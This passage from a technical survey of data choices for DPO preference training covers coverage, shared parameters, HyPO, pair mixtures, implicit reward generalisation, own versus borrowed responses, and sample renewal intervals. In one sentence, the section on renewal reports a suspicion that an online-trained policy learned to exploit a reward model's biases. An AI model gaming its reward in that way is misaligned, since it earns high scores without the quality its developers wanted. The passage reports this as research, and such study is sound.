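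Fixed data can also help an online method. Kim and colleagues build a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution, fixed before training, that spreads as evenly as possible over the feature space. In their setting, training with this sampler converges in two rounds and no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the target.

### Shared parameters can fill the holes

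Separate logits are a poor model of a neural network, which uses the same parameters for every response. Song and colleagues show that sharing parameters can let DPO find a good response that was not in its training data.

In the paper's example, two numbers describe each response: (1, 0) for the first, (0.5, 0.5) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst and contradict its conclusion.) The dataset compares only the first two responses.

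DPO learns from those comparisons that the second response is 4.5 better than the first. Moving from the first response to the second shifts half a unit from the first number to the second, so shifting a full unit must add 9. This correctly puts the third response 9 above the first. At $\beta = 1$, the third response's probability rises from 33% to about 99%, while the probabilities of both responses in the dataset fall.

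The same thing happened in a larger simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers. The training data were 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method raised the best response's probability.

The result was worse in a second simulation without the shared description, where 500 responses had independent rewards and the data covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, even though the data contained no information about which of those responses were good. Extrapolation is therefore only as reliable as the similarities the model has already learned. Gaps in a borrowed dataset presumably matter less when the missing responses resemble the ones present, and more when the source lacks a whole kind of answer that the policy tends to give.

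### HyPO adds samples but no labels

If the trouble with DPO is that nothing limits the policy on responses outside the dataset, one remedy is to sample such responses and apply the KL penalty to them. Song and colleagues call this Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, it computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of triplets, samples fresh responses from the current policy, and uses them to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It adds that estimate to the loss with a weight $\lambda$. Nobody has to judge the fresh responses or train a reward model.

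In the dataset without C, a very small $\lambda$ would break the tie between policies in favour of the one closest to the reference model. That policy gives C a probability of 0.112. HyPO would thus rule out the policy in which C dominates, but it couldn't identify C as the best response without a label.

The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and two models from the open Pythia family. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

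| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often and stayed closer to the reference model at both sizes. But its win rates are below those that other researchers got with PPO in a similar setup, so controlling the KL divergence evidently explains only part of the advantage of online methods. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better, and later experiments support this.

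The gains were smaller on general conversation. The team trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model responses with AI ratings. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for length, HyPO scored 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO takes extra time to sample responses during training, which DPO was supposed to avoid.

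### Common pairs can outvote important ones

Even with full coverage, the source of the responses matters, because the mix of pairs affects training whenever the policy can't express the true rewards. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the mix moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Call the responses D, E and F, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$:

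$$\pi_\theta(D) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(E) = \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \pi_\theta(F) = \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1$$

Raising $\theta$ makes D more likely and E less likely, and there is no way to raise both relative to F. Write $u = \beta\theta$. The implicit reward of D is then $u$ above F's, and E's is $u$ below F's. Each kind of pair pulls $u$ towards a different value:

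| Pair | True reward gap | Gap under the policy | Best value of $u$ for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| E over D | 1 | $-2u$ | $-0.5$ |
| E over F | 2 | $-u$ | $-2$ |
| D over F | 1 | $u$ | $1$ |

Two of the pairs call for a negative $u$, which favours E, the best response. D-F pairs call for a positive one. They contain no information about E, but the only way to fit them is to take probability away from it. The outcome depends on the counts. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited labels, the results are:

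| Training data | Probability of E | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| 80% D-E pairs, 10% of each other kind | 0.502 | 2.19 |
| One third of each kind | 0.481 | 2.17 |
| 80% D-F pairs, 10% of each other kind | 0.236 | 1.91 |

In the last row, every label is accurate and every kind of pair appears many times, yet DPO makes the model worse than it was before training. This starts to happen once D-F pairs make up about 65% of the data, if the other two kinds are equally common. A source can easily produce such a mix. For example, if it writes D and F 47% of the time each and E 6% of the time, and the developer discards pairs of identical responses, the remaining pairs have almost exactly the proportions in the last row.

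RLHF does better on the same data. A separate reward model isn't tied to the policy's single parameter, so it can learn all three rewards from the 80% D-F dataset. Maximising the RLHF objective over $\theta$ then gives E a probability of 0.664 and an average reward of 2.42. With an accurate reward model, this optimisation can't lower the average reward, because keeping the reference model is always an option.

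The reference model here gives every response a probability of one third, so it satisfies global coverage with a constant of only 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to reach the optimum. This is consistent with the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove under global coverage, because their proof also assumes that DPO has learned accurate implicit rewards on the data, which a policy with one parameter can't do here.

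Language models have billions of parameters, so the example with one parameter for three responses exaggerates the problem. Some indirect evidence that the problem still matters for them comes from AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose. AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number, which is added to the implicit reward and can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. A penalty prevents these numbers from absorbing anything that would have changed the policy under RLHF. The developer discards the numbers after training.

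The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Such a large difference suggests that limited expressiveness hurts the performance of real models, but AuxDPO's extra variables might also help for other reasons. Balancing the kinds of pairs in a dataset is an easier precaution, at least where a developer can tell them apart.

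### When chosen and rejected responses come from different sources

In many datasets, the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses from another, such as a strong model and a weak one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive DPO's target policy for this case without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that each pair combines two independent draws. Their proof differentiates the loss, but counting pairs gives the same result more quickly. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$. The dataset contains $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The odds that $a$ beats $b$ are therefore

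$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}$$

DPO fits the gap between two implicit rewards to the logarithm of these odds. This works for all pairs at once if the implicit reward of every response equals $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Substituting the definition of the implicit reward and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

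This formula contains no reward, so any feature that is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones gains probability, whether or not it is related to quality. The exponent magnifies the difference.

Suppose a certain opening phrase appears in 10% of the chosen responses and 1% of the rejected ones, and that the two sources don't differ otherwise. The reference model uses the phrase 1% of the time. Of the pairs in which only one response has the phrase, that response is the chosen one in 11 cases out of 12. At the optimum, the odds of the phrase rise by a factor of $11^{1/\beta}$:

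| $\beta$ | Share of responses with the phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9999% |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the chosen source's habit whenever the rejected responses come from the reference model. At the common setting of 0.1, a phrase that only one in ten chosen responses contain ends up in almost every response. A real run will probably stop well before this optimum, but it moves in that direction from the first step. If one source had written both responses in each pair and the judge had ignored the phrase, it would have been equally common in chosen and rejected responses, and the ratio would have been 1.

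The formula assumes independence, so it suits a dataset that pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer without judging them, but not one in which a judge compared two responses from the same pool. In that case, the quality of the loser affects which response could win. For the first dataset in the previous section, applying the formula to the chosen and rejected counts gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.193, 0.571 and 0.236, whereas the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives them 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343.

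A gradient step on the DPO loss can change the probability of a response that appears in no pair. Pan and colleagues also state a theorem that, read literally, rules this out, but their proof assumes that each response's log ratio can move by itself. This ignores two connections between responses. Probabilities must add up to 1, which is why C drifted from 0.100 to 0.104 in the example with separate logits. And a neural network's parameters affect many responses together, as when the unseen third response climbed to 99% in the example by Song and colleagues. It remains true that the loss exerts no direct pull on an absent response, but the response's probability can rise or fall as a side effect. A developer therefore can't count on a bad response staying rare just because the dataset leaves it out.

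### How well DPO's lessons carry over to other wording

A policy trained on responses it didn't generate will produce outputs worded differently from them, so it matters how well the learned preferences transfer. One way to test this is to score new pairs with DPO's implicit reward and compare the results with those of an ordinary reward model trained on the same triplets.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward model's accuracy was 3 percentage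 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

Those datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so the team also varied each separately. To change only the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its held-out prompts, with GPT-4 comparing new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B. To change only the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model in both tests.

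Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They first tested a popular explanation, that DPO's task is harder because its model must generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The language model trained as an implicit reward model couldn't produce a single correct route, but this evidently didn't stop it from recognising one. Its implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit reward model.

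Razin and colleagues' own explanation is based on how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum of log ratios for individual tokens. Suppose the chosen response begins with "Yes" and the training step makes that word more likely. The probabilities of all possible first words must add up to 1, so "Sure" may well become less likely, even though it would have begun an equally good answer. They derive this effect from the gradient and find that it tends to be strongest when each word is a likely substitute for the other.

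They then ran an extreme test in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data used four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both the explicit reward model and the implicit reward learned to rank these perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit reward favor disagreement when the wording was new.

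That dataset has only eight distinct responses, so a model can easily memorise their wording. A more realistic test, which trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, found a milder version of the same pattern. The explicit reward models were usually more accurate on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit rewards did as well or better. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lin and colleagues on new prompts, and neither study establishes which changes of subject are harmful. Both found that the implicit reward is less accurate when the same kind of answer is worded differently.

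With a borrowed dataset, DPO may teach the policy that a particular phrasing of a good answer is better than a particular phrasing of a bad one, but little of this may transfer to the policy's own phrasing of either. RLHF's reward model also has to score wording it didn't train on, but it seems better equipped to do so.

The difference also matters to developers who want to label fresh responses without paying for new judgements. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of training on a 2-billion-parameter DPO model, using its own samples. When they labelled the samples with the implicit reward, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 11.1%, compared with 13.9% when they used an explicit reward model trained on the same original triplets.

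## Choosing between the model's own responses and those of other models

A developer building a DPO dataset has four main options: an existing set of responses from other models, a fixed set sampled from the starting checkpoint, a mixture of the two, or fresh samples drawn from the policy during training. Researchers have compared all four since 2024, and none is best in every case. The best choice depends on the quality of the starting model, the task and the judge that labels the pairs.

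### What each option costs

A developer with 60,000 prompts might sample four responses to each, pair the best with the worst, and go through the prompts three times in training.

| Option | Responses to generate | Responses to score | Possible judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set from other models | None | None, if its labels are good enough | Whoever labelled it |
| Fixed set from the starting checkpoint | 240,000 | 240,000 | People or a model |
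| Half from each source | 120,000 | 120,000 | People or a model |
| Fresh samples throughout training | 720,000 | 720,000 | In practice, only an automatic judge |

With a single pass through the prompts, fresh sampling would need only 240,000 responses, the same as the fixed set. The fixed set requires fewer responses overall because the developer can reuse it in later passes and runs. For example, trying five learning rates requires generating five full sets of fresh samples, but only one fixed set.

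The number of responses grows quickly when developers want a wide range of quality to choose from. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study of multilingual preference training, sampled 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million responses per language and model. Its main experiments covered seven languages and two models.

Some of this effort produces no pairs. If the judge can only mark an answer right or wrong, a prompt is useful only when the samples include at least one of each. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independent samples give a usable pair is

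$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that eight samples include both a right and a wrong answer is 99% at $p = 0.5$ but only 15% at $p = 0.02$. Drawing 64 samples raises the chance at $p = 0.02$ to 73%, but takes eight times as much compute. In maths training by Lanchantin and colleagues, roughly half the prompts in each batch gave no pair because the model's answers were all right or all wrong. A response from another model can supply the missing right or wrong answer.

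Sampling new responses during training also requires a judge that can score them as training proceeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop for online DPO, in which the current policy generates several responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair for a DPO step. The loop then repeats. Unlike offline DPO, this method needs a reward model, but it doesn't need the extra value network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

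### The early case for the model's own responses

Three papers from 2024 suggested that on-policy data was the better choice. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues) found that sampling from the policy matters most when good responses are unlikely under the reference model. In that case, a fixed dataset tends to cover the target policy poorly. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues) found that online methods outperformed offline ones. Guo and colleagues had a language model label new pairs throughout DPO training, and human raters preferred the result to that of offline DPO.

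These results are not conclusive. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, point out that Tajwar and colleagues worked in a controlled setting unlike ordinary preference training, and that the gap Tang and colleagues found was smallest on general chat. Comparing an online method with a borrowed dataset also changes both who wrote the responses and how recent they are. Later experiments separate these factors.

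### Own and borrowed responses in every order

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, trying every order of the model's own responses and those of other models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through SFT and RLHF. Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had been through SFT only.

The borrowed data were about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of different models. For the model's own data, the team sampled two responses to each prompt from the model about to be trained on them, and sampled again before the second round. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of data. Each round made one pass through the data and used the checkpoint from the start of the round as the reference model.

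The scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Borrowed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Borrowed, then borrowed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Borrowed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then borrowed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

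Llama-3 did better at every point when trained on its own responses than on those of other models. One round of training on other models' responses raised its score by 3.1 points, and repeating the same data added only 0.1.

In the first round of training, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own. A second round on its own responses added 12.5 points if the first round had used other models' responses, but only 5.5 points if the first round had also used its own. Switching from its own responses to other models' responses for the second round added 8.5 points. Two rounds on its own responses left Zephyr below the level it had reached after one round on other models' responses.

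Phi-2 did slightly better with data from other models each time, but these differences are hard to distinguish from noise. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points.

### Why Zephyr needed borrowed data first

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In *preference injection*, the model seldom writes responses that the judge would rate highly, so it learns little from comparisons among its own samples. It benefits more from diverse responses that show it what the judge rates highly. In *preference fine-tuning*, the model can already produce good responses and benefits from comparisons between high-quality ones. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr reached it after a round of training on other models' responses, and Phi-2 stayed in the first.

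To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, the team trained Zephyr on a third dataset, in which another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had written both responses in every pair. GPT-4 preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59% of the time, after a correction for length, and the pairs were less diverse than UltraFeedback's.

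| Data for Zephyr | Gain in round one | Gain in round two, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3's responses | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own responses | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama-3's responses helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own, even though a better model had written them. In the second, they gave Zephyr most of the benefit that its own responses did. Before the length correction, the two final win rates were nearly identical, at 37.0% and 36.9%. This is good evidence that the contents of the pairs matter, and that the distinction between a model's own responses and borrowed ones partly reflects other differences in the data.

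This is weaker evidence that UltraFeedback helped because it was more diverse. The team measures diversity by the gap between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over pairs. Two very different responses would count as identical if the model gave them the same probability, and positive and negative gaps cancel in the average. UltraFeedback may have helped for simpler reasons, such as making answers longer. Zephyr's answers were very short to begin with, and their average length more than doubled after one round of training on UltraFeedback, compared with an increase of 55% after a round on its own responses. AlpacaEval's correction removes some of the advantage of length, but a fuller answer can also be better.

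### A cheap test before training

The same study proposes a test to show which stage a model is in. The developer takes 2,000 prompts from the borrowed dataset and samples two responses to each prompt from the current model. The judge compares each of these with both borrowed responses, making four comparisons per prompt. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on the model's own responses, and otherwise on the borrowed ones. Sun and colleagues estimate that the test takes 3.2% of one training epoch.

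Before any training, own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the test picked the better source for all three. After the round of borrowed data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and the test correctly recommended switching. (One caption defines the score as the borrowed responses' share, but the algorithm and the results only make sense the other way round.)

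The team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Across five models, each with three starting points, the test chose the better source in 14 of 15 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because for four of the models the same source came out ahead from every starting point, and some of the gaps were small. The favoured source changed only for Zephyr, which was also where the test failed. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on other models' responses then worked better by 3.1 points.

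Sun and colleagues attribute this failure to response quality, since GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's responses to the borrowed ones only 46% of the time. That check apparently compared a random Zephyr response with the borrowed pair's chosen response, which is a higher bar than the pair's average. It also used a different judge, and a developer's judge with unusual preferences will skew the test's recommendations.

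The theory behind the test also has a gap, because the test in effect measures which source's responses the judge prefers and ignores diversity, which is supposed to be what matters in the first stage. If the developer had used the test to choose between Zephyr's own responses and Llama-3's, it would almost certainly have recommended Llama-3's, but the gains in round one were similar, at 5.6 and 5.4 points. The test still seems worth running, since 8,000 automatic comparisons cost little, but the share is useful evidence only if it is well above or below half.

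### Maths and code against open-ended tasks

A single win rate can hide differences between tasks. Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's own two responses or samples from the starting checkpoint. The same reward model labelled both sets. They then split AlpacaEval's prompts by type:

| Type of prompt | Advantage of own responses over borrowed ones |
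|---|---|
| Maths | +5.7 points |
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Answer length did not explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that a maths problem has one right answer, and the model learns most from its own mistakes in trying to reach it. When a request has many good answers, as with a poem, a pool of models offers a wider choice of them than one model does.

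The advantage of other models' responses on open-ended tasks is the less certain half of the result. Each task type covers only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Even a type with 200 prompts would have a standard error of about 3 points on a win rate near 28%, as large as the differences for creative writing and recommendations. AlpacaEval also scores answers by a judge's preference, which is a rough measure of correctness in maths and code.

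Over all prompts, the two sources performed almost equally, at 27.3% for the model's own responses and 27.9% for those of other models. This is surprising because Sun and colleagues, using prompts from the same dataset, found that own responses gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a closely related model, a lead of 6.3 points. The two studies used different judges and training settings, either of which could explain the discrepancy. A developer therefore can't determine the better source for a model just by finding a paper that tested it.

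### Mixing the two sources

Li and Khashabi also trained on mixtures, keeping the total number of pairs constant. An even split between the two sources worked best of the ratios they tried. HyPO, in the table below, is the method from the previous section that trains on borrowed pairs and uses fresh samples only to control the KL divergence.

| Training data on UltraFeedback prompts | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
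|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Borrowed | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Borrowed, with HyPO | 18.1 | 27.9 |
| Half own, half borrowed | 20.6 | 29.4 |

The mixture also did best on HelpSteer2, a second preference dataset, beating own data by 5.9 points for Tülu and 4.0 points for Llama. Its lead was larger for Tülu, which had only been through SFT, than for Llama, which had already had preference training. The mixture also requires generating only half as many responses as a dataset of own data alone.

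Variety alone doesn't explain the benefit. The pair tried to get more varied responses from Llama itself. Sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 (higher temperatures make unlikely words more common) gave win rates of 26.9%, 26.8% and 26.2%, and asking Llama for a different answer each time gave 21.4%. The reward model scored these responses much lower on average than those in the mixture, so the extra variety came largely from bad answers.

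The quality of borrowed responses also matters, because those in UltraFeedback come from models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. When Li and Khashabi kept only the 40% of borrowed pairs with the highest total reward and added an equal number of pairs of the model's own responses, the result improved further. A developer with a large public dataset therefore has good reason to discard much of it.

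Pan and colleagues tested a much smaller proportion of the model's own responses. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback, using the model's own samples as the rejected responses in 10% or 20% of the pairs and keeping the chosen responses the same.

| Chosen responses | Share of own data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K (maths) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
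| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poorer | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poorer | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, taking 10% of the data from the model's own responses added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval, and doubling that share added nothing more. With poorer chosen responses, the gain was only 1.0 point over a dataset with the matching average reward, which scored 26.7. The paper uses a baseline of 25.8 for this comparison, but that score belongs to a dataset with even weaker chosen responses. Adding the model's own responses evidently can't make up for weak chosen responses.

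Despite the gain, truthfulness fell by about 2 points in the good set. These results are compatible with the finding that an even mix works best, since this experiment uses the model's own responses only as rejected responses and tests shares only up to 20%. Together, the two studies suggest that a small share of the model's own responses can help a lot if the other models' responses are good, and that an even split is worth trying for developers with the resources to do so.

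### When the borrowed responses come from a weaker model

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that DPO improves a model only when it trains on the model's own responses. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and trained it on pairs of them. The chosen response was the one with the highest reward, and the rejected one had a reward about two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. They then repeated the experiment using responses from aya-3B, another multilingual model, instead.

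The study reports 14 results for each source, covering seven languages with separate and joint training. The average gain over the untrained model was about 0.55 points with the model's own responses and 0.15 with other models' responses. These gains were small and varied by language. Other models' responses did better in Danish, and a single gain of 3.6 points in Italian accounts for much of the lead of the model's own responses. Without Italian, which has only three test sets, the gap between the sources shrinks from 0.4 points to about 0.2.

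The paper attributes the gap to the origin of the responses rather than their quality, but the experiment can't separate the two. aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B, and the reward model gave its responses lower scores in every language. The team also sampled from aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, which makes the 64 responses to each prompt more alike and leaves less contrast to learn from. A fair test would need responses from another model that are at least as good as EuroLLM's own. The study does show that a weaker model's responses are a poor substitute, which fits the results of Sun and colleagues on models that already outperform the one supplying the responses.

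### How often own samples need renewing

*Iterative DPO* keeps a model's own responses from becoming outdated by training the model on a whole dataset, sampling a new dataset from the trained model and repeating. Llama-3's two rounds of training on its own responses are an example. Each round took roughly 480 updates, with about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128, and the second round added 10.5 points.

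*Semi-online DPO* renews the samples more often than that, but not at every update. Lanchantin and colleagues tested several sampling intervals on general instructions, using the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model as in the maths runs mentioned earlier. A program had checked the answers in the maths runs, but here a reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4o judged the final models on two benchmarks.

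| Updates between renewals | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never renewed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

In maths, renewing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as renewing them at every update, given standard errors of a little over 1 point. In instruction following, an interval of 100 made training too unstable to use, but intervals of 5 or 10 came close to fully online training. The one exception was a lower Arena-Hard score at an interval of 10, and that drop did not appear when a different version of GPT-4 judged the responses. Stale samples hurt results far more in instruction following than in maths, where training on the fixed set already achieved over half of the possible gain.

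Longer intervals save time because the policy that generates the responses stays the same until the next renewal, so one group of machines can answer all the prompts for that interval in parallel while another trains. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to design protein sequences, uses semi-online DPO for this reason. It samples at a higher temperature than in evaluation to get more varied candidates. *SVSR* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, renews its pairs on a schedule, uses a stronger model as the judge and filters out ambiguous pairs.

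No single interval will suit every project. The instruction runs had only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them about every 32 updates, and an interval of 100 meant several passes without new responses. A higher learning rate or a lower $\beta$ also moves the policy further per update. Measuring the change directly probably makes more sense. A developer could repeat the earlier comparison test, using the old samples in place of the responses borrowed from other models, and renew the dataset when the judge clearly prefers the new responses.

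Renewing the samples during training can also cause problems. Lanchantin and colleagues found that maths responses could suddenly become very short when the reference model stayed fixed, and that updating it together with the sampling model reduced this risk. In every maths run with renewed samples, whatever the algorithm, the model's choice of words became much less varied, which makes later pairs more alike. In the instruction runs, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. Training on instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both tasks together raised it to 57.3%.

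Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from online DPO. On Danish tasks, training on a fixed set of the model's own responses gained about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, which would mean that the usefulness of fresh samples depends on how well the reward model labels them. The experiment covered one language and used 16 samples per prompt instead of 64, and they call the result suggestive.

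### Renewing only the rejected responses

A cheaper design keeps a fixed set of good chosen responses and draws only the rejected ones from the current policy. It needs no judge during training, because the developer assumes that the chosen response is better. Pan and colleagues prove that this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

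Early in training the implicit rewards are near zero, so the factor $\sigma$ is about one half for every pair. The rejected responses then contribute the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples, which is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Only the term for the chosen responses remains, and it equals the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. As the implicit rewards grow, the rejected responses begin to affect the gradient, mainly by adding a mild KL penalty.

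The experiments agree fairly well with the theory. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

Zhang and colleagues cite this theorem to explain why their online run failed, but it doesn't apply to that run. The policy wrote both responses and the reward model decided which to reject, so the rejected responses were no longer a random sample from the policy and their contribution didn't cancel. In practice, renewing only the rejected responses brings little of the benefit of online training. If a developer has good chosen responses but no judge, SFT does nearly as well for less work.

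### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest doing the work in the following order. The thresholds come from a few models, so they are starting points for a project's own tests.

1. **Settle on a judge.** Use a program that checks answers where the task allows it, and otherwise a reward model or language model. Keep a different judge for evaluation. If only people can label the responses reliably, rule out fresh sampling and plan for a fixed dataset.

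2. **Sample from the starting model.** Draw several responses to each of about 2,000 prompts. For tasks with checkable answers, count how many prompts have both a right and a wrong one. For other tasks, compare the samples with the available borrowed responses, and keep a separate count for each type of task.

3. **Choose the source for the first round.** If own responses win fewer than about 40% of comparisons, or rarely include a right answer, begin with borrowed data. If they win more than about 60%, begin with own data. In between, or if the project covers both maths and open-ended writing, use half of each and drop the weakest borrowed pairs.

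4. **Run a small trial.** Train on a few thousand pairs from the chosen source and on the same number from the closest alternative, with the same prompts and judge. Similar models have given different answers in different studies, so this trial deserves more weight than any published result.

5. **Sample again after each round.** Repeat the comparison with the new model, since a model that needed borrowed data at first may now learn more from its own. Stop when the evaluation judge finds no further gain.

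6. **Shorten the interval only if it pays.** If new rounds keep helping and the automatic judge still agrees with the evaluation judge, try renewing the samples within a round. Every 100 updates is a reasonable start for maths, and every 10 for tasks with a reward model.

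## Collecting, labelling and storing the triplets

After choosing a source of responses, a developer still has to decide which prompts to use, how many responses to collect for each, who scores them and which ones to pair. Published pipelines differ at every step. The early decisions take the most work to change, because new prompts need new responses and labels, while a developer who has kept the scores can try another pairing rule in minutes.

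### Selecting the prompts

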